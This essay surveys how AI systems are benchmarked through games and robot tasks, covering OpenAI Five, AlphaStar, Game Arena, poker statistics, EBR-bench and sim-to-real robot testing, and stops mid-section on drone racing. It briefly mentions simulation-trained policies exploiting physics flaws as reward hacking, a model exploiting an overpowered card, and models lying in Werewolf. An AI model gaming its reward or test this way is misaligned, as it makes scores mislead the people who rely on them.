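The 42 defeats are more informative. They came from 29 teams, but one team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reports that these ten wins were consecutive and that the team used "split-pushing" throughout, with its players attacking different parts of the map separately. This strategy avoids the large group battles that OpenAI Five relied on heavily. Ten losses in a row would practically never happen if each game carried a 0.6% risk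 of defeat, so the team had evidently found a method it could repeat.

People found weaknesses in AlphaStar too. Komincz won a live rematch in January 2019 against a new version that had trained for only seven days. He harassed it with small attacks, and it managed its army badly in response. Korzekwa later examined games in which players believed they had met AlphaStar on the public server. In some, it trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck to a failing plan.

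OpenAI's public trial was a better test of robustness than AlphaStar's because its opponents knew whom they were playing and could try again. AlphaStar's opponents did not know, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. But OpenAI's 99.4% win rate was against self-selected players of mixed ability, so it measures skill less well than AlphaStar's rating.

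### Fast hands and a wider view

In chess and Go, how a program receives the position and moves the pieces makes little difference to how well it plays. AlphaGo, for example, had a person place its stones. In StarCraft, seeing and acting quickly are part of the skill, so AlphaStar's interface could determine who won a match.

In the December 2018 games, AlphaStar received a list of all visible units across the map, with their properties, while human players have to move a camera to see different areas. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

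The average action rates were misleading. DeepMind later added a note that rapid-fire keys had inflated Wünsch's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Korzekwa compared those bursts with 15 games between professionals. Komincz's fastest moments in one game came early, when he switched repeatedly between groups of units to little effect, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when its actions mattered more.

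In combat, professionals mostly peaked at 200–350 actions per minute, measured over five seconds, and Korzekwa could not confirm any peak above about 450. AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions per minute in combat 14 times and 500 six times, with perfect accuracy. These figures are approximate because Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, but they make it likely that speed substantially affected the result.

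DeepMind then changed the interface. The final AlphaStar had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap still allowed bursts of up to 792 counted actions per minute. AlphaStar acted about 110 milliseconds after each look at the game, and it chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

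AlphaStar still received data instead of an image, could aim at targets outside the camera's view more precisely than people can, and had information that a human would need to remember or work out. Wünsch, who approved the conditions as fair, was a member of the research team. Rock Paper Shotgun also cautioned that comparing action counts ignores how many actions people waste.

The final version looks weaker against professionals than the December scores suggest. Vinyals and colleagues estimated Wünsch's rating at 6,334. By their formula, AlphaStar would win about 46% of games with its best race and 19% with its worst against a player with that rating. The interface cannot explain the whole change, because the final version also had to handle more races and maps, and Wünsch had played the December match with a less familiar race. But the researchers found in a separate experiment that the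 camera view did reduce performance.

OpenAI Five had similar advantages. It saw details such as every visible unit's health at once, while people have to click to find them. Its average reaction time rose from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version, close to the 250 milliseconds people typically take to respond to something they see. However, Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who observed that an earlier version with a reaction time of about 200 milliseconds still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people.

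### What a fair contest would require

Canaan and colleagues list seven conditions for a fair contest. Applied to the final AlphaStar, they give a mixed picture:

| Condition | What both sides would need | AlphaStar's position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | A camera view, but as data |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | A capped action rate, but no mouse or keyboard |
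| Experience | The same amount of practice | 44 days, with 16,000 games running at once for each agent |
| Knowledge | The same access to what others have learned | 971,000 recorded games; people can also study recordings |
| Computing power | Equal resources for thinking | One consumer graphics chip in play, but far more in training |
| Psychology | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | None |
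| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | Only what the game data contained |

A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of continuous play. OpenAI Five trained on more than 10,000 times as much.

Canaan and colleagues point out that a machine would have to be essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood person to meet every condition. People also apply the conditions unevenly. They praise a human player for staying calm or knowing more about the game, but may consider the same advantage unfair in a machine.

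The conditions that matter therefore depend on the purpose of the test. Testers should limit an AI's speed if they want to learn whether it makes better decisions than people, but not if they are choosing a system for a job that needs fast reactions. A game that appears to require planning and cooperation may also have a simpler way to win. Noam Brown, an AI researcher then at Meta, told VentureBeat in 2022 that bots had beaten people at the shooting game Counter-Strike since the 1990s through fast reflexes and accurate aim.

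### What carried over

In 2018, OpenAI said it would ultimately judge its Dota system by "its application to real-world tasks". The trained system had no such application, and OpenAI retired it from competition after the match against OG. VentureBeat reported that an expert StarCraft II model could not competently play another game with similar rules.

Even updates to the same game took work. OpenAI used a method it called "surgery" to adapt a trained network to new rules or inputs so that training could continue. It did this more than twenty times, and one game update came only eight days before the match against OG. Surgery preserved much of the system's skill, but a new network trained from scratch on the final version of the game beat the original in more than 98% of games. Training the new network took two months and about a fifth of the computing power. OpenAI Five could play alongside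 human teammates without extra training, even though it had practised only with copies of itself.

The training system was more useful than the Dota player it produced. OpenAI used the same software, Rapid, and the same learning algorithm, PPO, to train a robot hand to turn a block, at first entirely in simulation. PPO was older than OpenAI Five, but the Dota project showed that it could handle a much harder problem with enough computing power. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithmic ideas but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It later used PPO and people's ratings of model answers to train the language models behind ChatGPT.

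By 2022, OpenAI was using games less as benchmarks as it shifted its focus to other areas, including language, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2019 that its methods needed huge amounts of experience, which could be impractical to collect outside a simulation, and this may be one reason for the shift. Language models could instead learn from text people had already written, and one model could help with many different tasks.

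Critics thought the games had taught researchers little. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that such systems had not "really created value in the world outside of playing that game". François Chollet, then at Google, argued that researchers already knew a large enough network could master a game given enough training examples, and attributed the interest in famous games to publicity.

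The best reply is that a benchmark can lead to useful methods even if the winning system is useless elsewhere. Canaan and colleagues observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often make its methods less dependent on human expertise, fast reactions or a particular game. The robot hand and the later use of PPO support this reply for OpenAI Five. For AlphaStar, DeepMind suggested weather prediction, climate modelling and language as possible uses, but at that point these were only hopes. AlphaStar had itself borrowed techniques from language modelling. A win rate cannot show whether a method will be useful elsewhere, so researchers have to try it on another task.

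## Language models in game leagues

DeepMind and OpenAI built AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five to play one game each. Since 2025, researchers have also had general language models play games. Developers train these models mostly on text and sell them for work such as writing and programming. Nobody needs a language model to play chess, because specialised engines such as Stockfish are far stronger. Researchers use the game to test general abilities such as planning, so a result matters only if it helps predict how the model performs on other tasks.

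Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published in August 2025, argues for returning to games. Fixed tests suffer from contamination and saturation. Having people judge the answers avoids both problems but makes the results subjective. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve.

### How Kaggle Game Arena works

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena with chess in August 2025. Software called a harness connects each model to the game and enforces the rules. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, models in the first league received the position as text, had no tools, and played moves without a prior check that they were legal.

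The launch event was a knockout between eight models, with up to four games per match. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. The official ranking came from a separate league in which every model played every other. Google announced more than a hundred matches per pair, while Chessdom reported "40+" for the first list. The organisers turned the results into Elo-like ratings.

Such a league needs many more matches as it grows. Eight models make 28 pairs, but 20 models make 190, or 19,000 matches at a hundred per pair. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler for a league of ten games that gives more matches to pairs whose order is still uncertain. In the eight games without teams, it saved about 62% of the matches.

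Game Arena added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. In Werewolf, players talk in ordinary language while a team of villagers tries to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Models play both sides, so they have to detect lies and tell them. The poker game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players hold private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips.

Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Google makes both models and runs the league. Kelly calls the platform independent, but Google has also published the code for the games and harnesses, which is a better safeguard because outsiders can inspect it.

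### Ratings without an outside reference

Ratings from a closed league only show how the models compare with each other, so the best one could play like a beginner or a grandmaster. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted result, and if all the models improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

Comparisons with people or engines solve this problem. Chessdom gave estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, and noted that a program needs a rating of about 3000 to enter the main championship for chess engines. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1686 would score about one point in 1,900 games against one rated 3000.

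Scores from a few human players give only a rough reference. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, five people with ratings from 1700 to 2400 attempted a set of 20 puzzles. The players rated 2400 and 2035 each solved 75%, while one rated 2265 solved 50%.

A strong engine can play far more games. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each against a superhuman poker program. They measured losses in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, and adjusted the results for luck:

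| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Grok 4 | 60.0 |
| A program that always folds if it can | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |

A league of these models would have shown that GPT-4o was better than GPT-4, but would not have revealed that GPT-4o did no better than a program that gives up every hand. The engine also provided a single scale for measuring almost three years of progress. Simple errors caused part of the remaining gap. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched.

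However, the engine does not adapt to its opponent, so it cannot reveal every weakness. Provost and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every time to one who noticed the pattern. The language models' betting was similarly predictable, so a human professional might beat them by more than the engine did.

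### Libratus and the treatment of luck

The best-known test of a poker program compared it with human players. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus specifically for heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Chess champions have played matches of six games, but a short poker match is almost worthless as evidence because luck has too much influence on the result.

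The standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves an average result, shows why. Provost and colleagues' engine beat an earlier champion program by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. If 4.1 is one standard error, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 0.041 × √150,000, or about 16 big blinds. For a match of n hands, then:

standard error per 100 hands = 100 × 16 ÷ √n

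After 1,000 hands of poker, the standard error of a player's win rate is about 51 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, so 1,000 hands are far too few to distinguish their skill from luck. It would take about 410,000 hands to reduce the standard error to 2.5, which would put a true win rate of 5 two standard errors above zero. In chess, about 15 games would typically be enough to detect a 200-point rating advantage with the same confidence.

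For 120,000 hands, the formula gives a standard error of 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus's margin was about 3.2 times that, and a player only as strong as its opponents would win by that much in fewer than one in a thousand matches. The organisers also dealt the same cards twice with the seats reversed, which cancelled some of the luck. An earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. That match lasted 80,000 hands, and by the same formula a player as strong as its opponents would lose by that much about 5% of the time.

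Some contests between language models have been far too short to separate the top players. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credited o3's victory over eight other models to consistent play. But FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives final totals of $136,691 for o3 and $133,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after 3,799 hands each. With a big blind of $20, o3 led by about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. The formula gives each player a standard error of 26 big blinds per 100 hands. Results vary less at a table with many players, but even half that error would be too large to show which of the top two was better.

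Statistical corrections can reduce the number of hands needed. Provost and colleagues used AIVAT, which estimates how much chance events helped each player and removes that from the result. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, about a tenth as many hands are needed.

### Learning from repeated play

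A league rating measures how well a model plays now. Human workers who start badly may improve with practice, and Epoch AI points out that if AI systems can too, testing them before release won't show the limit of what they can do, including at dangerous tasks.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests language models on a long card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. A model plays the opening section ten times and can take notes. The first eight attempts are for learning, and the score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the model completes in the better of the last two.

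The first results were poor. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on July 1, leading models did not improve in up to 30 attempts. An experienced human player had completed 20 objectives.

Fatigue explained much of the gap. It removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round this way and lasted about 7.7 rounds per day, while an expert loses about 0.6 and lasts 15. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although they could use most of their attempts to experiment. Detailed advice from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

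Epoch AI then changed the test to separate learning from initial skill. It compared a model's score after ten attempts with its score when it had only two, both of which counted. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more. These results made the July finding out of date.

Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Using the card was not cheating, and the best player in Epoch AI's human trial had used it too. But the card let players avoid most of the planning that the benchmark was meant to measure, so Epoch AI banned it.

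The ban probably improved the test's construct validity, but it made the human comparison less exact. Thirteen people completed the human trial, which ended before the ban, so their scores come from slightly easier conditions than those for new models. Epoch AI now reports that leading models perform above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

Generality Labs, an outside auditor, praised EBR-bench as a game but found that its note-taking setup might understate how well models can learn. Models often filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in place. Epoch AI decided not to make the models reorganise their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

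### Games the models have not seen

An obscure game may still appear in a model's training data. Epoch AI keeps the game behind its chess-style puzzles secret, which protects against contamination but also prevents outsiders from judging how unfamiliar the game is. Models have also improved at these puzzles.

Another approach is to invent new games. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules and code for each game, trained an opponent through self-play, and measured how often language models could beat it. They can generate more games when the old ones become familiar, and the trained opponents provide a reference outside the group of models being compared.

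In 2026, several news outlets reported that people still beat AI at unfamiliar video games, based on a paper by Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's prediction that a language model would meet "almost certain failure" at a game it had not seen before.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* explains that earlier programs trained by trial and error can fail after small changes to a game's colours or layout. Programs that search ahead need a fast, accurate simulation, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models that did well at famous games often relied on software written for each game. Togelius and colleagues proposed a harder test, in which a system would have to learn any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person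 needs.

*AI GameStore*, a paper from February 2026, tested models on 100 games based on app-store charts. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

The prediction of almost certain failure no longer holds for newer models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%. Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. About 500 members of the public were tested to set that baseline, which was the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

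The score depended heavily on the harness. Astra reached 99.9% when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. These games also lack the fast action and realistic scenes of many commercial video games, so the result does not show whether Astra could pass Togelius's test. Progress on commercial games has been fast too. In October, Epoch AI reported that leading models, which months earlier could barely win the card-based video game Slay the Spire at all, won over 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

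### Whether the games test skills needed at work

Kelly claims that Werewolf tests communication, negotiation and handling ambiguity, and that AI agents need "the same capabilities" to work with people and other agents in companies. Both Werewolf and such work involve persuading others and noticing when their statements conflict, but this resemblance is weak evidence of construct validity. In Game Arena, a model persuades other models, and the arguments that work on them may not work on a customer or colleague. Many negotiations at work also lack Werewolf's fixed roles and clear winner.

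Some evidence links game results to performance on other tasks. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analysed about 38,000 matches between 57 models and some human players in 30 games. It separated losses caused by timeouts or repeated illegal moves from losses in properly completed games, and estimated a small set of underlying skills. Those estimates can be used to predict how models do on mathematics problems, for example. However, newer models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a game could predict mathematics scores without testing any skill specific to mathematics, let alone office work.

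The strongest argument for AlphaGo was that its training methods proved useful elsewhere. That argument does not apply to Game Arena, which ranks models that developers have already trained for other purposes. Its value as a measure therefore depends on whether its scores predict anything useful. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) are more cautious than Kelly about DeepMind's work with newer video games. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, they write that the tasks "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world".

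Researchers could test Kelly's claim directly by having models with similar general ability but different Werewolf ratings negotiate with people. If the higher-rated models reached better agreements, the game would measure something useful that other benchmarks miss. Google's announcements of Game Arena don't include such a comparison.

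## Robot handling tasks: scores in simulation and on real robots

Robotics researchers run the same control program on the same task in a simulator and on a real robot, then check whether the simulated score predicted the real one. Most of these tasks involve handling objects, such as picking up a can, opening a drawer or folding a shirt. Google's announcements of Game Arena don't include this kind of comparison.

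Roboticists call a robot's control program a policy. It receives camera images, and often a written instruction, and outputs movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which developers make by training a model that handles images and text on recorded robot movements.

### Why researchers score robots in simulation

A trial on a real robot needs a workspace and a person to put everything back afterwards. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated versions of two common robot setups. On one consumer graphics card, the simulator ran about seven times as fast as a real trial.

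A simulated arm can hit the table repeatedly without breaking anything. Researchers can also easily repeat a trial with a can in exactly the same spot for every policy, or change only the lighting.

Scoring is also easier in simulation because the software tracks the exact position of every object. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task that counts as a success only if at least 150 ml of water passes through the dripper and no more than 5% spills. With a real robot, someone would have to measure the spilled water.

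### Where simulation and reality differ

A simulated can is only an approximation of a real one, unlike a simulated chessboard. Whether a gripper can hold the can depends on friction, weight and balance, which take a long time to measure. Li and colleagues instead assigned friction based on each object's material and looked up typical densities with GPT-4 or Google. They chose mostly rigid objects, which physics software simulates reasonably well. Cloth, rope and liquids are harder to simulate.

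The simulated arm may also move differently from the real one. Li and colleagues recorded the commands of a real robot picking up a Coke can and replayed them in simulation. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm drifted off course and missed the can. They then adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its path matched the recording.

Small differences in camera images can greatly change a policy's success rate. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one retouched version.

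Delays cause trouble on real robots because objects keep moving while a policy works out what to do next, whereas a simulator can pause. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports on tests of OpenAI's language model in both settings. In simulation, the model could take extra steps to raise its success rate. The paper found this much harder on real robots because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

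A success rate alone can hide delays. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on a simulated test, reports that success fell only from 90% to 80% when researchers withheld feedback about errors in the robot's movements, but the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

A simulator contains only the objects that someone put into it. Li and colleagues spent the most effort in their simulated scenes on objects with moving parts, such as a cabinet with drawers. A real kitchen also has sticking drawers and wet plates, and there may be a bag on the floor.

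These differences can make a policy look worse or better than it is. A policy trained in simulation may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers can reduce the gap by varying the simulated physics and images during training, but testing is still needed to measure how much of it remains.

### When an inaccurate simulator is still useful

Li and colleagues argue that a simulator need not copy reality exactly. It only has to be realistic enough that a policy which does better in simulation also does better on a robot. Suppose researchers test three policies on a real robot and in two simulators:

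| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 80% |

Simulator 1 overstates every policy's score by 40 to 50 points, but it ranks the policies correctly. A laboratory could use it to pick the best policy, C, but a factory that took the 90% as a forecast would get only 40 to 50% on real robots.

Simulator 1 would also understate progress. C improves on A by 30 points on the robot but by only 20 in the simulator. C's successor could gain at most 10 more points in the simulator, even if it gained 50 on the robot.

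The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the real and simulated scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. The correlation is 1 for Simulator 1 despite its inflated scores, and 0.5 for Simulator 2, which puts B and C in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), because some ranking mistakes matter more than others. For every pair of policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these:

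MMRV = (sum of each policy's largest violation) ÷ (number of policies)

Simulator 1 has an MMRV of 0, the best possible score. In Simulator 2, A has a violation of 0, and B and C each have a violation of 0.15, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 3, or 0.10. If B's real success rate were 48%, swapping B and C would give an MMRV of 0.013. That mistake would hardly matter, since a few more trials on the real robot might reverse their order.

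### What paired trials found

Li and colleagues named their simulated environments SIMPLER and compared them with real robots over about 1,500 trials. They tested six policies on a robot developed by Google:

| Task | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 0.976 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.942 | 0.027 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.056 |

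A less demanding method, which checks how closely a policy's movements match recorded demonstrations, did far worse, with an average correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

The choice of policies probably made them easier for SIMPLER to rank. Three of the six were versions of RT-1 from different stages of training, including the very beginning. Almost any reasonable test would rank a barely trained policy below a finished one. Ranking several good policies is harder, and researchers need to do that as the field advances.

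SIMPLER also predicted some of the conditions that would cause failures. The scores of two versions of RT-1 fell by an average of 4% on real tables with new plain colours and 25% on tables with new patterns. In simulation, they fell by 2% and 24%. The simulator also predicted that Octo-Base would be unusually sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm. The researchers tested this by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than RT-1-X.

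More realistic images did not always make the simulator a better guide to real-robot performance. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the original graphics gave an MMRV of 0.087. Using a photographed background and a retouched drawer worsened it to 0.142, but retouching the robot as well brought it down to 0.050. The researchers suspect that policies do badly when parts of a scene don't match. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also calls for validating simulators with paired measurements instead of trusting them because they look real.

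Newer simulators can learn from recordings how a scene will change, so nobody has to write down the physics of each object. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, both in such a simulator and on real robots. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile, and scores were averaged over 20 starting arrangements. Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation on all four tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high. Ropes and piles are a harder test of a simulator than the mostly rigid objects in SIMPLER.

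### Small changes to a popular test

Many benchmarks have developers train and test policies entirely in simulation, so a policy can score well by memorising the simulated scenes. Two groups investigated this in 2025 by altering LIBERO, a popular suite of simulated handling tasks.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that had scored over 90% on the standard test fell to 0.0%. The paper concluded that the policies had memorised sequences of movements and the layout of the scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested seven kinds of change and found that modest ones, especially to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, cut scores from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference because, as further experiments showed, the policies tended to ignore them completely.

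The drop to zero shows that the standard scores were a poor measure of general handling skill. The policies may still have learned something, because even a policy that grasps well will fail every time if it reaches for where the bowl was before it was moved.

Separate scores for each type of change are more informative than one total because they can show whether a policy still works when positions change, or only when colours and wording do. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used LIBERO-PRO in this way, with 200 trials for each combination of task group and type of change.

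*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) also varied the strength of each change. It tested a version of the robot model GR00T-N1.7 trained for LIBERO:

| Change | Success, mildest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in a different position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Errors in the reported position of the gripper | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 42.5% |
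| Reworded instruction | 61.5% | 62% | 61% |
| Distracting objects | 72% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

This model's score fell when instructions contained typing errors, which suggests that it uses the instructions. Its steady score on reworded instructions is therefore more encouraging than the similar finding in *LIBERO-Plus*. Scores rose when distracting objects were added, which shows that a change designed to make a task harder may not do so.

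These tests run only in simulation, but some of the weaknesses they reveal also appear on physical robots. Li and colleagues found that moving the camera substantially lowered physical robots' success, while changes in lighting and distracting objects had relatively little effect.

### Tests on real robots

Trials on real robots avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but their results are hard to compare because each laboratory has its own lighting, cameras and furniture, and robots change as their parts wear. Roboticists have tried to solve this by using standard sets of objects, holding competitions at a single site, or giving outside teams remote access to shared robots. Li and colleagues note that somebody then has to maintain the equipment for years.

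The small number of trials is another problem. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a test of 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Two such tests could easily rank two policies in the wrong order, even if one policy's true success rate were 10 points higher.

*RoboArena* (2025) spreads testing across many laboratories and allows for differences between them. Evaluators compare two policies at a time, without a fixed set of tasks, and RoboArena combines their preferences into a ranking. The first study compared seven policies in more than 600 paired trials, or about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs if the trials were evenly spread. It found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one site.

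The method covers far more tasks and settings than one laboratory could provide. But it relies on people's judgement and, like a language model leaderboard, mainly shows how policies compare with each other.

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, uses a fixed test called Ember-0. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials each. XDOF spreads the trials over six workstations to reduce the effect of differences between machines, and people label missed grasps and collisions. The company can run all 480 trials in a day.

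OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of the trials, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. With 480 trials, chance would typically move the overall score by only about 2 points, so the improvement is clear. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts. Scores for single tasks are less precise, since 30 trials can leave a standard error of 9 points.

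### A simulated humanoid and a car factory

Robots have recently improved much faster than before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks, including five that Playground has tracked since January 2025. On those five, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. General language models took the top two places, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. But Playground reports that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

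Two results from November 2026 show why a single success rate is a poor measure of progress in robot handling. Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

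GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The total score therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If Artificial Analysis had replaced the piano with another task as hard as the laundry, Astra would have scored 51% instead of 61%.

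The same month, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, while a second model tracked the overall workflow. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, with a success rate of 96%.

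Astra's 61% covers ten varied tasks in unfamiliar rooms, while the factory robots' 96% covers one task in a setting for which their developers could prepare. The difference therefore does not mean that the factory robots were more capable, or that reality was easier than simulation. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives lower success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5 on some other tasks, with 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

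The two tests also gave their models different ways to control the robot. In robot experiments described on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* site, language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised an existing controller or had simple tools for steering the robot.

The factory result is also harder to interpret because Google did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the production line, as 宋 (2026) points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. If 96% meant 48 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. With 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

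The 96% success rate would also mean a much more reliable robot if it were measured per container rather than per bracket. At 96% per bracket, with independent errors, a robot would fill a container of ten brackets without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model's performance, which then fell only slightly on the real Mercedes line. The size of that drop is more useful to a factory than a score from a simulated kitchen, but 宋's account gives no figure for it.

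## Drone racing and table tennis: robots against professionals

Drone races and table tennis matches have clear winners, as chess games do, but they take place in the physical world. In both sports, robots have competed against professionals who wanted to beat them, whereas most tests of how robots handle objects have no human opponent.

Racing drones are small aircraft with four propellers that fly through a series of gates. Human pilots wear a headset that shows live video from a camera on the drone, so the sport is called first-person-view (FPV) racing. In table tennis, a robot arm plays against a person on a regulation table.

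Robots in both sports learn mainly in simulation, where a crash does no damage. But their scores come from real races and matches, so a robot that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulated physics will hit a gate or miss the ball.

### How Swift learned to race

Early autonomous racing drones were slow. The fastest at a 2016 competition reached 0.6 metres per second, about half walking pace. At the 2019 AlphaPilot competition, the best two teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

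Swift, developed by researchers at the University of Zurich and their colleagues, was the first system to race drones at the level of human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts. One estimates the drone's position and speed from a camera and a motion sensor, and corrects the estimate when it detects the corners of a gate. The other is a control policy, a small neural network that uses this estimate to set how hard the propellers push and how fast the drone turns.

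The researchers trained the policy in four steps:

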